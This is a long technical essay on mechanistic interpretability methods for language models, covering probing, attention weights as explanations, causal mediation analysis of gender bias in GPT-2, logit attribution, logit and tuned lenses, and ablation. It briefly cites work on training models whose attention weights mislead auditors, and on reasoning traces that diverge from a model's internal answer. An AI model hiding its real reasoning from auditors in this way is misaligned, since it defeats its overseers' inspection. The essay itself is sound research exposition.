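A probe can find phrase boundaries far more accurately than guessing, which would be right about 59% of the time, yet removing the boundary information from the model doesn't hurt its word predictions. In contrast, when the word to predict is masked, removing part-of-speech information (the 12-tag version) lowers accuracy on determiners such as "a" from 82% to 17%, though accuracy on nouns falls by only about nine points. In some sentences the model then predicts "rotate" where it had predicted "and".

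Across the six properties, probe accuracy had almost no correlation with the damage from removing each one (a rank correlation of about 0.09). Six properties are too few to establish a general rule, but a single counterexample shows that decodable information can go unused, and phrase boundaries seem to be one.

Elazar and colleagues also conclude that dependency labels are important for predicting words, but their evidence for this is poor. They removed 738 of the 768 dimensions in BERT's vectors, which leaves very little information of any kind, and removing dimensions at random did nearly as much damage. On masked words, both kinds of removal gave the same accuracy, 4.67%, which by the paper's own rule is no evidence that BERT uses the labels.

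A claim that a model does not use a property should also specify where in the network this holds. Only the output step comes after BERT's final layer, so the table shows only that this step does not need phrase boundaries. On masked text, removing them from the middle layers lowered accuracy somewhat. The 12-tag parts of speech mattered most around layer 3 and again in layer 12, but a probe could read them accurately only towards the end of the network, so a researcher using a probe to find the important layers would have missed layer 3.

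Elazar and colleagues acknowledge that the method removes only what a linear classifier can find, and that later layers sometimes recover the property. They also note that it may remove other information that correlates with the label. To check for this, they gave the true labels back to the damaged model and retrained its output step. This restored word prediction for most properties but only to 74% for dependency labels, so in that case the method had removed other information too.

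### Attention weights as explanations

Attention weights were the other popular kind of correlational evidence. Papers often displayed them as heat maps over the input, suggesting that the brightest words were responsible for the output. In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) tested this on small models for classifying text and answering questions. In most of these models, a recurrent network reads the text in both directions and produces a vector for each word, and a single attention layer then averages the vectors to make a prediction. Jain and Wallace argued that if the weights explain the prediction, they should agree with other measures of which words matter, and different weights should lead to different predictions.

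Agreement was weak. On film reviews, the rank correlation between attention weights and gradients (how sensitive the output is to each word) averaged 0.37, where 1 would mean an identical ranking. The correlation between attention weights and the effect of deleting each word was about 0.3. Replacing the recurrent network with an encoder that treats each word separately raised the correlation with gradients to about 0.65. Agreement was probably weak because a recurrent network's vector at "waste" can depend on every word in the review, so a large weight there need not mean that the word itself mattered. Transformers also mix information between positions, so the same caution applies to their attention patterns.

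Jain and Wallace then changed the attention weights while leaving the rest of the model alone. They shuffled the weights at random, and also searched for weights that differed as much as possible from the originals while changing the output by at most 0.01. In one negative review, the model had put much of its attention on "waste". An alternative set of weights that attended to "was" gave the same prediction, and shuffling the weights changed the output by a median of only 0.006. Such alternatives were common, but when a model had predicted diabetes from a hospital record, moving its attention usually did change the prediction, perhaps because a few words in the record are enough to identify the disease.

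Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, objected that no model had produced these alternative weights. Jain and Wallace had found them separately for each text, after cutting the attention layer off from the parameters that compute it. It is no surprise that many weightings give the same answer when the output is a single number and the text has 179 words. Wiegreffe and Pinter also pointed out that attention hardly matters on some of the datasets, so shuffling the weights there shows very little. A model sorting AG News articles scored 0.960 on F1 (a measure of accuracy that runs up to 1) with uniform weights and 0.964 with learned attention.

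They therefore trained whole models to copy the original's predictions while attending to different words. On film reviews, such a model matched the original's accuracy with clearly different attention, so working models can have alternative attention patterns, though these were less extreme than the ones Jain and Wallace had found. They also fixed each model's attention weights inside a simple classifier that processes words one at a time. On the diabetes records, this classifier scored 0.753 with the original weights, 0.503 with the adversarial ones and 0.404 with uniform weights. On film reviews, the scores were 0.905, 0.700 and 0.863. Learned attention therefore contains information about which words are useful for the task.

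The two papers agree more than their titles suggest. Wiegreffe and Pinter distinguish a plausible explanation, which makes sense to a person, from a faithful one, which describes how the model reached its output. They defend attention as a source of plausible explanations, but accept that their adversarial models are a reason for caution for anyone hoping for faithful ones. *Learning to Deceive with Attention-Based Explanations* (2019) describes training models whose attention weights could mislead an auditor. It also recounts an experiment in which Serrano and Smith set the largest attention weights to zero and often had to remove a great many before the prediction changed. Mechanistic interpretability needs faithful explanations, which a heat map of attention weights can't establish alone.

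### What correlations are good for

Correlations are a sensible way to find candidate components to test, because one forward pass gives the activations of every component, whereas testing by intervention takes a separate run for each. In 2019 Jesse Vig noticed from attention patterns that head 5.10 in GPT-2 small seemed to connect pronouns to the nouns they refer to. In *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP*, Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues (2020) intervened on every head in the model and found that 5.10 was among the three with the largest effect on a task that depends on what a pronoun refers to.

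Correlations can also rule hypotheses out. Elazar and colleagues argue that if a probe does no better than chance, the information isn't there, so the model can't be using it. This is right in principle, but the conclusion applies only to the kind of probe that failed. If a linear probe performs at chance, the model may still store the property in a non-linear form. A probe with too little training data may also fail for reasons unrelated to the model.

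*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses probes to predict whether patching in an activation from a model's written-out reasoning will recover the right answer. Activations from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could score well just by detecting position. To control for this, the experimenters trained control probes on labels shuffled among activations from the same position. All 50 of the main probes beat their controls. Because the labels come from interventions, these probes are at least tracking something with a known effect on the output.

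### Three levels of causal claim

Judea Pearl, a computer scientist whose work underlies much of modern causal inference, sorts causal questions into three levels: association, intervention and counterfactual. *Position: Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) applies this scheme to research on language models, using the example of chat models' refusal of harmful requests and the jailbreaks people use to get round it.

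| Level | Question | A positive answer supports | It does not support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Association | Do the activations at this layer predict refusal? | One can decode refusal from this layer | This layer computes refusal |
| Intervention | Does changing the activations change how often the model refuses? | Changing them affects refusal under the conditions tested | This is the refusal mechanism, or the effect extends to new jailbreaks |
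| Counterfactual | On this prompt, where a jailbreak worked, what change would have made the model refuse? | That change would have caused refusal in this run | The same change works on other prompts |

A correlation between a model's activations and its behavior doesn't show that the activations cause the behavior. Suppose that activations in some layer predict refusal perfectly. An earlier layer might have detected something about the prompt that affects both these activations and the refusal, by separate routes. Changing the activations would then have no effect on the refusal. An observer who only records activations and outputs can't distinguish this case from one in which the layer causes the refusal, however many prompts they collect.

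In a pilot study of 186 claims from 50 interpretability papers, Joshi and colleagues compared what each claim's method could establish with what its wording implied. They found that readers could take roughly half of the claims to mean more than the evidence supports. Typical cases were patching results described with words such as "encodes" or "the circuit", and probing results reported with verbs that can suggest a causal role. The count depends on assigning each verb to a level, and they concede that some of these verbs may just be conventional in the field. The count measures loose wording, and they do not present it as a rate of false findings.

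A patient who took drug A can't also have taken drug B at the same moment, so nobody can observe what drug B would have done to her. Statisticians call this the fundamental problem of causal inference, and medical trials work around it by comparing groups. Vig and colleagues point out that neural networks don't have this problem. Researchers can run the same sentence through a network as often as they like, change one thing inside the network, and compare the two outputs directly.

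Joshi and colleagues are more cautious. They place patching at the level of intervention, partly because a counterfactual requires specifying exactly which variables stay fixed, and they consider most counterfactual claims about language models unverified. I don't think this conflicts with the point about networks. Running a prompt with a changed activation shows how the change affects the model's output on that prompt, but it does not by itself show how the change affects other prompts or whether the activation represents the concept researchers have named it after.

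### Total, direct and indirect effects

Intervening on the prompt can show that a word affects the output, but not which components carry its influence. Researchers can use causal mediation analysis to divide the effect between routes through the network. The method measures how much of a treatment's effect on an outcome passes through a variable in between, called the mediator.

Vig and colleagues explain the idea with an example of Pearl's. A drug acts on a disease, but it also gives some patients headaches. These patients take aspirin, which has its own effect on the disease. Aspirin is the mediator, and there are three effects to measure:

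- The total effect compares patients' health with the drug to their health without it, and lets them take whatever aspirin they then take.
- The natural direct effect is the change from giving the drug while each patient takes only the aspirin they would have taken without it.
- The natural indirect effect is the change from withholding the drug while each patient takes the aspirin they would have taken with it.

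"Natural" means that each patient's aspirin is at the level that patient would have chosen under one of the two conditions, rather than at one dose for everybody. The direct and indirect effects are hard to study in people because nobody can see how much aspirin a patient would have taken on a drug she didn't take, so medical researchers need further assumptions to estimate them. In a network, one can run the treated input, record the mediator's value, and impose that value while running the untreated input.

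In the language-model version, the treatment is an edit to the prompt and the mediator is a neuron or an attention head. Vig and colleagues used it to study gender bias. Given "The nurse said that", GPT-2 is more likely to continue with "she" than with "he". Their outcome is the probability of the pronoun that goes against the stereotype, divided by the probability of the one that fits it:

y = P(he) / P(she)

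The edit changes "nurse" to "man". (For a profession stereotyped as male, such as "doctor", they change the word to "woman" and turn the ratio over.) Write y(man, z_nurse) for the ratio when the prompt contains "man" but the mediator z has the value it takes on the "nurse" prompt, and likewise for the other combinations. In this notation, which is a little simpler than the original, the effects on one prompt are:

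total effect = y(man, z_man) / y(nurse, z_nurse) − 1

direct effect = y(man, z_nurse) / y(nurse, z_nurse) − 1

indirect effect = y(nurse, z_man) / y(nurse, z_nurse) − 1

The published figures are averages of these over many prompts. Dividing by the original ratio makes prompts with very different starting ratios comparable.

For "The nurse said that", the model gives "he" a probability of 3.1% and "she" 22.4%, a ratio of about 0.14. For "The man said that", the probabilities are 31.5% and 2.4%, a ratio of about 13.1. The total effect is 13.1 / 0.14 − 1, or 92.6 (about 93.8 with unrounded ratios). Changing one noun therefore multiplies the odds of "he" over "she" by more than 90.

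This number reflects more than bias. A model with no stereotype about nurses would give "he" and "she" equal probability after "nurse". If it gave them the same probabilities as GPT-2 does after "man", its total effect would still be 13.1 / 1 − 1, or about 12, because it associates "man" with "he". A component with a large effect on this measure may therefore be carrying ordinary information about gender as well as the stereotype.

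To measure a neuron's indirect effect, one runs the model on "The man said that" and saves the neuron's activation at "man". One then runs the model on "The nurse said that", replaces the same neuron's activation at "nurse" with the saved value, and lets the rest of the network continue as usual. If this raised the ratio from 0.14 to 0.21, the neuron's indirect effect on this prompt would be 0.5. To measure the direct effect, one copies the activation the other way, from the "nurse" run into the "man" run. Copying an activation between runs was later called activation patching.

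The indirect effect measures how much a neuron influences the model's output, which a probe can't do. A neuron might take such different values on "man" and "nurse" that a probe could tell the words apart perfectly, and still have an indirect effect of zero.

### Gender bias in GPT-2

Vig and colleagues combined 17 sentence templates with 169 professions to make 2,873 prompts. The average total effect was 112.28 in GPT-2 small and 0.12 in a network of the same design with random weights, so the effect comes from training. The largest GPT-2 had an effect of 225.22, but the effect did not increase steadily across the sizes in between.

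One of their breakdowns looks wrong. They report an average effect in GPT-2 small of 129.36 for professions stereotyped as female and 15.16 for those stereotyped as male. But most of the professions are in the male group, so the overall average should be far below the reported 112. The figures fit together much better if the two labels were swapped by mistake.

Single neurons had small effects. In GPT-2 small, the effects of patching each neuron separately summed to 4.0, while patching all of them at once had an effect of 112.3. The researchers conclude that neurons work synergistically, each amplifying the others. Some of this gap may come from the choice of scale. The logarithm of P(he)/P(she) is a logit difference, so contributions that add in the logits multiply in the ratio. Ten neurons that each double the ratio have individual effects of 1, which sum to 10, but together they multiply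 the ratio by 1,024, a joint effect of 1,023. By the same reasoning, many tiny effects that sum to 4.0 would give a joint effect of about 54 (e to the power 4, minus 1), roughly half the observed value. In the largest model, this calculation gives about 17 against an observed 225, so scale may not explain the whole gap. This is only a rough check, because the figures are averages over prompts that differ widely.

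For attention heads they used Winobias, a set of sentences in which a pronoun could refer to either of two people. One prompt is "The nurse examined the farmer for injuries because she". A natural continuation is "was caring" if "she" is the nurse and "was screaming" if "she" is the farmer. The edit changes "she" to "he", and the mediator is a head's attention pattern. The experiment therefore changes how strongly the head attends from the pronoun to each word, while the information it takes from those words still comes from the original prompt.

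The effects were much smaller here. The average total effect in GPT-2 small was 0.25 after Vig and colleagues dropped the sentences with a negative total effect and the weakest quarter of the rest, which left 87 of 160. Across all 160, the average was 0.115. The results for heads therefore come from sentences on which the model already behaves as the stereotype predicts.

A few heads in the middle layers had most of the influence. A search that added heads one at a time, always choosing the one that increased the effect most, matched the effect of changing all 144 heads with only 10. The first six came from layers 4 and 5, and a randomly initialised model showed no such concentration. Many of the other 134 heads reduce the effect, so the search leaves them out. The ten heads match the net effect of all 144, which includes those reductions.

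The concentration in a few heads also appeared in Transformer-XL and XLNet, two other models that predict text from left to right. In BERT and similar models, it depended on how the researchers scored the continuations, because these models fill in blanks and there is no single obvious way to get the probability of a phrase such as "was caring".

### When direct and indirect effects add up

The direct and indirect effects sum to the total effect in a linear system, but they need not in general, even though any influence either passes through the mediator or goes around it. The drug example shows why. Suppose that a patient takes aspirin if and only if she has taken the drug. We score recovery as 1 and illness as 0, and measure effects as differences.

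If she recovers only when she has both medicines, the total effect of the drug is 1. The drug without aspirin does nothing, so the direct effect is 0. Aspirin without the drug does nothing, so the indirect effect is also 0. If either medicine alone cures her, the total effect is still 1, but the direct and indirect effects are 1 each and sum to 2. Networks can contain both arrangements. A neuron may fire only when two inputs are present, and two components may each be able to do the same job alone.

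The sum comes out right if changing the mediator makes the same difference under either prompt:

y(man, z_man) − y(man, z_nurse) = y(nurse, z_man) − y(nurse, z_nurse)

Statisticians call this a no-interaction condition. Adding y(man, z_nurse) − y(nurse, z_nurse) to both sides and dividing by y(nurse, z_nurse) gives the total effect on the left and the sum of the direct and indirect effects on the right.

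Vig and colleagues were surprised to find that the effects of attention heads in GPT-2 roughly added up. They compared the two sides of the condition for each head on each Winobias sentence in their set, and a line fitted to the points had a slope of 1.04 and explained 78% of the variation. This is less surprising for single heads, because most of them change the ratio very little, and almost any smooth function is close to linear over a small enough range. The sum was also about right when they changed all the heads together, which is a harder test. In that experiment, the indirect effect through attention was larger than the direct effect in every GPT-2 model except the smallest. The direct effect may come partly from the pronoun itself, since "he" could make "was caring" less likely whoever the sentence is about.

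For neurons, the direct and indirect effects trivially add up to the total, because patching every neuron at the profession word reproduces the edited run exactly and leaves no direct effect. For anything between a single head and a whole layer, the size of any interaction is an empirical question, so a researcher who wants the direct effect should measure it rather than subtract the indirect effect from the total.

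## Reading direct contributions to the output: logit attribution

Logit attribution splits an output logit into the amounts that each component adds directly. This is possible because the last step from the residual stream to the logits is almost linear. The method gives a first look at every component from one ordinary run of the model. The algebra comes from Elhage and colleagues' 2021 framework.

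### Splitting the logit difference

On an IOI prompt, the model predicts the next token from the row of the residual stream at END. That row is the sum of the outputs c₁, c₂, … that the embedding, heads and MLPs have written there. The only nonlinear step in the final layer normalisation is the division by the row's standard deviation σ. Elhage and colleagues point out that researchers can fold the other steps into the weights beforehand. The mean subtraction and learned scale then become part of the unembedding matrix, and the learned shift adds a constant to each logit.

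Let d be the unembedding direction of the correct name minus that of the wrong name, after this merging. Then:

logit difference = (c₁·d + c₂·d + …) / σ + constant

Logit attribution fixes σ at the value the model computed on this prompt, so each component's contribution is c·d / σ. The contributions and the constant must add up to the model's actual logit difference, apart from rounding, so a larger mismatch means the code has a bug.

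A made-up model with two dimensions and four components shows the arithmetic. The difference between the unembedding directions is (2, −1), the normalisation scale is given as 0.5, and there is no constant term.

| Component | Output | Dot product with (2, −1) | Contribution (divided by 0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding | (0.1, 0.1) | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| Head A | (1.0, −0.5) | 2.5 | 5.0 |
| Head B | (−0.4, 0.6) | −1.4 | −2.8 |
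| MLP | (0.3, 0.2) | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| Sum | (1.0, 0.4) | 1.6 | 3.2 |

Head A increases the logit difference between the correct name and the wrong one, while head B reduces it. Head A's contribution is larger than the total, so saying that it "explains 156%" of the logit difference would be odd. Contributions with mixed signs are better reported in logits than as shares.

### When the scale changes

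All contributions on a prompt share the same σ, so freezing it affects neither their signs nor their ranking. But the frozen value is correct only for the original row, because removing a head's output would change the row and its standard deviation. In the example, removing head A leaves a sum of −0.9. With σ still at 0.5, the logit difference falls from 3.2 to −1.8, a drop of 5.0, as in the table. If σ for the remaining row were 0.3, the logit difference would fall to −3.0, a drop of 6.2.

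Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, measured how much freezing the normalisation scale affects logit attribution in GPT-2 small. They subtracted each head's output from the final row, recomputed the normalisation, and recorded the change in the logit of the correct next token. This change is the head's direct effect on the output. Here the head is the cause, and the later components are the mediators that the effect bypasses. On 1,000 sequences of 512 tokens, attribution with a frozen scale differed from the direct effect by an average of 49% of the direct effect's typical size, with a 95% interval from 30% to 66%.

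That is a large error for a method that people often describe as exact. It may be smaller for logit differences, because a change of scale also multiplies any amount that all the logits share, and subtracting one logit from another cancels that amount. Baroni and colleagues measured single logits, so their figure doesn't show whether the error is smaller for differences. Someone who needs accurate values for a few heads can recompute the normalisation for each one without running the model again.

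The same group also fine-tuned GPT-2 small for 300 steps while replacing the row's own standard deviation with a fixed average, one normalisation layer at a time. The replacement made the last step linear, so the error fell to zero. The loss on held-out text from a filtered version of the Pile, a public training corpus, rose from 2.79 to 2.88. Baroni and colleagues advise caution in using the new models as stand-ins for the originals, because their internals are similar but not identical.

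Some components may act mainly through the scale. A neuron could write a large vector orthogonal to every token's unembedding vector. It would contribute nothing directly to any logit, but it would increase σ, which would shrink the differences between logits and make the model less confident. Earlier work had linked certain "confidence neurons" in GPT-2 to layer normalisation, and Baroni and colleagues found that these neurons were inactive in the models without it.

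### From layers to heads to source tokens

Researchers calculate contributions on many prompts and average them. Each prompt needs its own d, because the correct and wrong names change, and its own σ. The prompts need to be balanced here too. If John were always the right answer, a head that writes a little towards "John" regardless of the sentence would seem to be solving the task.

The easiest components to start with are the embedding, whole attention layers and whole MLPs. The embedding at END is that of the word "to", so its contribution can only reflect which words tend to follow "to". (In an example from Elhage and colleagues, the embedding of "Barack" can directly raise the logit of "Obama".) If a few attention layers contribute most of the total, the next step is to split them into heads, which is also exact. An MLP's output is likewise the sum of its neurons' outputs, each a fixed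 vector multiplied by the neuron's activation.

A head's contribution can be split once more, by the position that the information came from. The head's output at END is a weighted sum over earlier positions j, so the part from position j is:

contribution from j = A_j · (W_O W_V x_j)·d / σ

Here A_j is the attention from END to j, and x_j is the normalised row that the head reads there. If nearly all of a head's contribution comes from the position of the correct name, there is reason to suspect that the head copies the name. The formula takes the attention pattern as given, so it doesn't explain why the head attended to that position. The row at the "Mary" position also contains more than the word "Mary", so the split shows where the head got its information but not what that information was.

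One can split x_j further into the outputs of earlier components. This requires freezing the scale of every layer normalisation along the way, and Elhage and colleagues warn that contributions passing through different sets of layers are then hard to compare. This further splitting also works only for attention, because an MLP's activation function is nonlinear.

Negative contributions are also findings. The IOI circuit has both name mover heads, which raise the correct name's logit, and negative heads, which lower it. A researcher who plots only the top positive heads, or takes absolute values, would miss that the model contains both.

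*Detecting and Understanding Vulnerabilities in Language Models via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024) uses attribution to trace a model's errors. The task is to predict the third letter of an acronym, and a first analysis found that GPT-2 small relied mainly on heads 10.10, 9.9 and 8.11. An automated search for misclassified examples showed that the model often failed when the correct letter was A or S. The researchers calculated each head's contribution along the logit-difference direction for these examples and found that head 10.10 was also the main source of the errors. They then projected its output onto the direction of each capital letter to see which letters it promoted. An average over successful prompts would have hidden this head's role in the failures.

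### The logit lens

Adding up contributions layer by layer gives a running total of the logit difference. One can do the same for the whole vocabulary, by taking the unfinished row after some layer and applying the final normalisation and unembedding to it, as if the later layers had written nothing:

logit lens(h) = W_U · LayerNorm(h)

The result is a ranking of possible next tokens at each layer. The blogger nostalgebraist proposed this "logit lens" in *interpreting GPT* (2020). For a pair of names, it gives the sum of all contributions so far, divided by the scale of the unfinished row instead of the final one. Some descriptions, including the one in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, omit the normalisation, which changes the relative sizes of the logits.

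In the largest GPT-2, which has 48 layers, early layers often give nonsense, middle layers give words of roughly the right kind, and late layers converge on the final prediction. For the text "GPT-3, an aut", from the abstract of the GPT-3 paper, the middle layers give "oreceptor" and later layers give "oregressive". Elhage and colleagues see their approach as a finer version of the same idea. Since the row is a sum of many outputs, they prefer to study those outputs individually.

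An unfinished row won't necessarily make sense in this way. As nostalgebraist notes, a model could rotate its vectors at every layer and still compute the same outputs, and the lens would then show gibberish. He suggests two reasons why GPT-2 doesn't do this. Each layer adds to the row instead of replacing it, and training usually penalises large weights, which encourages many small changes over a few big ones.

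Even when the lens works well, it can give an incomplete picture. One test sentence in *interpreting GPT* uses the word "plasma" twice in the same phrase. The model correctly predicts the second "plasma", but the word becomes the top-ranked token only in the last few layers, even though the model must have kept some record of the first "plasma" in order to copy it. *PatchLens* (2026), which adapts these tools for non-experts, warns that a top-ranked token at layer 10 may be overwritten later, and that information the model relies on may never appear as a top-ranked token.

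The logit lens works less well on some other models. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues, 2023) shows a passage on which the logit lens gives nothing interpretable before layer 21 of GPT-Neo-2.7B, even in a variant that keeps the model's last layer. On BLOOM and OPT 125M, its top guess in more than half the layers is often the token the model has just read.

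They also found that the lens is biased. They averaged the probability it gives each token over a large sample of text and compared this with the average for the model's final output. In most layers of GPT-Neo-2.7B, the two averages differed by 4 to 5 bits of KL divergence, the usual measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. For comparison, the final outputs of the 160-million and 12-billion-parameter Pythia models differ by 0.0068 bits. The lens may therefore rank a word higher at layer 15 than at layer 10 because its bias has changed, rather than because the layers in between computed something relevant to the prediction.

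### The tuned lens and other corrections

Belrose and colleagues trace the problem to two assumptions. The logit lens replaces the output of all later layers with zero, but those layers may add something far from zero on average. It also assumes that all layers represent information in the same way, whereas the statistics of the rows drift from layer to layer and a few dimensions have enormous variance in some layers. Their tuned lens corrects for both with a matrix A and a vector b for each layer:

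tuned lens(h) = logit lens(A·h + b)

Training adjusts A and b so that the result matches the model's own final distribution as closely as possible. For the models in the study, this took under an hour on eight GPUs. The tuned lens had much less bias than the logit lens, and its predictions had lower perplexity (a measure of how badly a model predicts text) in every model family tested.

The choice of lens can reverse a result. Belrose and colleagues counted the layers Pythia 12B goes through before its top answer stops changing, and correlated this count with how late in training the model settled on its answer. On a test of whether two questions mean the same thing, the correlation was 0.585 with the tuned lens and −0.340 with the logit lens. The tuned lens gave the higher correlation on eight of 11 tasks.

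However, the tuned lens is a trained probe. It is trained to match the model's output rather than the true next word, so training doesn't reward it for predicting better than the model. It can still produce the model's answer from a layer where the model hasn't yet computed it. If a row at layer 5 contains the clues to an answer and layer 9 combines them, the matrix A may learn to combine them at layer 5. A confident reading there then means only that the answer can be predicted from that row.

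Belrose and colleagues tested whether the lens relies on directions that the model also uses. They searched for the directions that most influenced the lens, erased each one from the model's activations, and measured the change in the model's output. At layer 18 of Pythia 410M, a direction's influence on the lens and its influence on the model had a rank correlation of 0.89, and no direction was influential in the lens but not in the model. This is good evidence that the lens and the model use the same directions, but weaker evidence about timing. In a related test on a smaller model, the lens and the model responded to changes less similarly in earlier layers.

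Recent work gives a mixed picture of how far to trust either lens:

- *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* (2025) finds the logit lens hard to trust in early layers, where its top guesses come mostly from the tens of thousands of rarer tokens, much as random picks would. The tuned lens favours very common words there. After checking for an artefact, the researchers conclude that this reflects the information in those layers. But a lens trained to match the output should fall back on common words whenever a row tells it little, so these guesses are weak evidence that the model is considering those words.
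- *Surrogate Fidelity* (2026) repeated one of its analyses with a tuned lens on 100 yes-or-no questions and saw no significant change. The check used one random seed and only some of the layers.
- *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* (2026) uses the logit lens to read off whether a model has already committed to an answer partway through its written reasoning. It compares the results with Patchscopes, a method that inserts an activation into a separate prompt and lets the model put it into words. In the middle layers, the two agreed on 75.6% of steps, and in all the other cases Patchscopes found the answer and the lens did not.

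In the third paper, an independent method agrees with the logit lens when the lens finds the answer. The two disagree in about a quarter of all steps, all of them steps where the lens doesn't find it. A positive reading from the lens therefore deserves more trust than a negative one. These results contradict the paper's conclusion that the independent method confirms any mismatch the lens detects between a model's reasoning and its internal answer.

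A newer alternative, the "Jacobian lens" of *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026), replaces the trained matrix with an average of the model's derivatives over 1,000 prompts. This average estimates how a small change to a row at one layer would change the final rows at the same and later positions. The lens therefore shows which words a row makes the model more likely to produce, then or later, including words it may never write. While Claude Sonnet 4.5 counted to five, the lens showed "halfway" and "done". The readings are noisy in roughly the first third of the model, and the basic version covers only concepts that fit in a single token.

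All these lenses are useful for deciding where to look. *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026) applies the logit lens to the row before each attention step and each MLP to find where a model counting letters loses the correct answer. The next step in such a study is to change the components at that point and see whether the answer comes back.

### Contributions that later layers erase

Elhage and colleagues suggest that scarce space in the residual stream may be why later components sometimes delete what earlier ones wrote. Halfway through a 50-layer model, the neurons that have written to the stream outnumber its dimensions 100 to 1. Because of deletion, logit attribution can credit a component for writing something that points towards a token's unembedding direction, even if a later component removes it before the output.

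Janiak, Rager and colleagues (2023), in *An Adversarial Example for Direct Logit Attribution*, found a clear case in GELU-4L, a four-layer model trained on web text and Python code. To track how much of a component's output b is still present in a later row a, they used the projection ratio:

projection ratio = (a·b) / (b·b)

The ratio is 1 when the output is fully present and 0 when it is gone. For head 0.2, which is in the first layer, the ratio stayed close to 1 through the first two layers and dropped to 0.12 after the third layer's attention step. Six of the eight heads in that step wrote in the opposite direction to head 0.2 and together removed about 91% of its output.

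To test whether these heads were responding to head 0.2, Janiak and colleagues subtracted its output from what the six heads read through their values, leaving everything else unchanged. The ratio after that step was now 0.91, so most of the erasure depends on the heads reading what they erase. The ratio fell again later in the network, which suggests that other components also take part.

The next experiment measured how this erasure affects attribution. On 30 samples of training text, it compared head 0.2's contribution to the logit difference between the model's top two predictions with the erasing heads' contribution. The correlation was −0.70, and the erasing heads cancelled on average about 61% of head 0.2's apparent contribution.

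They then wrote four prompts that make head 0.2 look important. In one of them, the model completes "It's in the cupboard, either on the top or on the" with "bottom", and attribution gives head 0.2 a substantial share of the preference for "bottom" over "top". But the head's contribution hardly changed when they replaced its input with unrelated text, and this held across 300 random texts. The other heads with high contributions lost most of them when their inputs were replaced in the same way. Head 0.2 evidently writes something that favours "bottom" whatever the sentence is about.

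The full list in this case contains a positive term for head 0.2 and negative terms for the heads that erase its output, and the sum is correct. The mistake is to read each term as a separate influence on the prediction. That reading suggests that one head supports "bottom" and several oppose it, when those several may only be removing information the model no longer uses. A negative contribution should therefore be checked for erasure before anyone calls the head a suppressor, and the projection ratio is an easy way to do this.

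Janiak and colleagues studied one head in one small model and say it is unclear how common this is elsewhere. They recommend using prompts with different correct answers, so that constant contributions cancel, and combining attribution with activation patching.

### Why an exact account is not an intervention

Many important components make little or no direct contribution to the output. An induction head that predicts "Dursley" after the second "Mrs" relies on a previous-token head. That earlier head writes nothing about "Dursley" to the position where the model makes its prediction, so its direct contribution to that logit is close to zero. Elhage and colleagues give this pair as an example of how looking at heads in isolation goes wrong. On IOI, too, attribution finds the heads at the end of the circuit but gives little or no credit to the heads that determine where those heads attend.

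A causal claim is about what would have happened if a component had behaved differently, and a list of contributions from a single run is compatible with very different answers. In the earlier two-dimensional model, with the scale fixed at 0.5, removing head A lowers the logit difference by 5.0 if the other components ignore head A. If head B only reverses part of what head A wrote, removing head A also removes head B's contribution of −2.8, so the logit difference falls by only 2.2. Later components may also make up for the loss, which researchers call self-repair.

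The contributions are the same in all these cases because the original run is the same. To tell the cases apart, a researcher has to run the model again with head A changed and decide what to put in its place. A further difficulty is that attribution uses zero as its baseline, comparing each component with one that writes nothing. In normal operation, a component may always write something, and later layers may have come to depend on its average output.

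## Removing components: ablation

To ablate a component, researchers replace its activation with an uninformative value, run the rest of the network as usual, and measure how much the score changes. This tests whether the behaviour needs the component given the rest of the network, because the new score also depends on how the remaining components respond. Ablation measures a component's total effect on the output, including its effect through later layers, whereas logit attribution measures only its direct effect.

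Ablation resembles lesion studies in neuroscience, which infer what a part of the brain does from what patients lose when an injury damages it. Saldaña Ulloa describes a classic case in which some injuries leave patients unable to read but still able to write, and others do the reverse. Neurologists call this a double dissociation and take it as evidence that the two abilities depend on partly separate systems. The first kind of injury alone would be weaker evidence, since reading might just be easier to damage than writing.

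Researchers who first ablated artificial networks expected that removing an important component would badly damage performance. *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) cites a 2018 study by Morcos and others for this expectation, which is often false in language models.

### What to put in the component's place

Suppose that a head writes a single number. It writes 5 on every prompt, plus 1 if some fact of interest is true and minus 1 if it is false, so later layers only ever receive 6 or 4. If the fact is true on half of the prompts, the usual kinds of ablation do the following:

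| Method | Replacement value | Shift from the original |
|---|---|---|
| Zero ablation | 0 | 4 or 6 |
| Mean ablation | 5, the average over a set of prompts | 1 |
| Resample ablation | 4 or 6, the head's value on another prompt chosen at random | 0 or 2 |
| Optimal ablation | the constant that does the least damage | depends on the later layers |

All four remove the fact, because the replacement doesn't depend on whether the fact is true for the current prompt. Zero ablation also removes the constant 5. Later layers may depend on that constant, so the score could drop sharply even if the fact had no effect on the score. Wang and colleagues found zero ablation noisy on IOI and suggested this as a possible reason.

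*Every Ablation Is a Dose* (Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) proposes a scale for comparing these methods. A component's normal value on a prompt is 1, its value on a matched prompt with the opposite fact is −1, and the midpoint is 0. In the example, mean ablation scores 0 on every prompt. Zero ablation scores −5 when the fact is true, which reverses the signal at five times its normal strength, and +5 when the fact is false, which exaggerates the correct signal fivefold. In both cases, zero ablation gives later layers a very strong signal that the fact is false instead of removing the information.

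Mean ablation has a milder version of this problem, because the head never writes 5. The average of many real activation vectors may resemble none of them. Resample ablation uses only values the head produces, but these can conflict with what other components have written about the prompt. It also shifts the head's output further on average than mean ablation does. The mean squared shift is the variance of the head's output for mean ablation (1 in the example), twice the variance for resample ablation (2), and the variance plus the squared mean for zero ablation (26).

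A single resample is weak evidence because in the example it leaves the head's value unchanged half the time. McGrath and colleagues, who credit the method to Chan and others (2022), used replacements from 15 other prompts and still saw large differences from one replacement to the next.

Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, separate two ways in which a replacement can hurt a model. It deletes information about the prompt that later layers needed, and it may also insert false or incoherent information, which they call spoofing. Only deletion is relevant to whether the model needs the component. They therefore look for the constant that does the least harm:

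a* = the value a that minimises the average of L(M(x, a), M(x))

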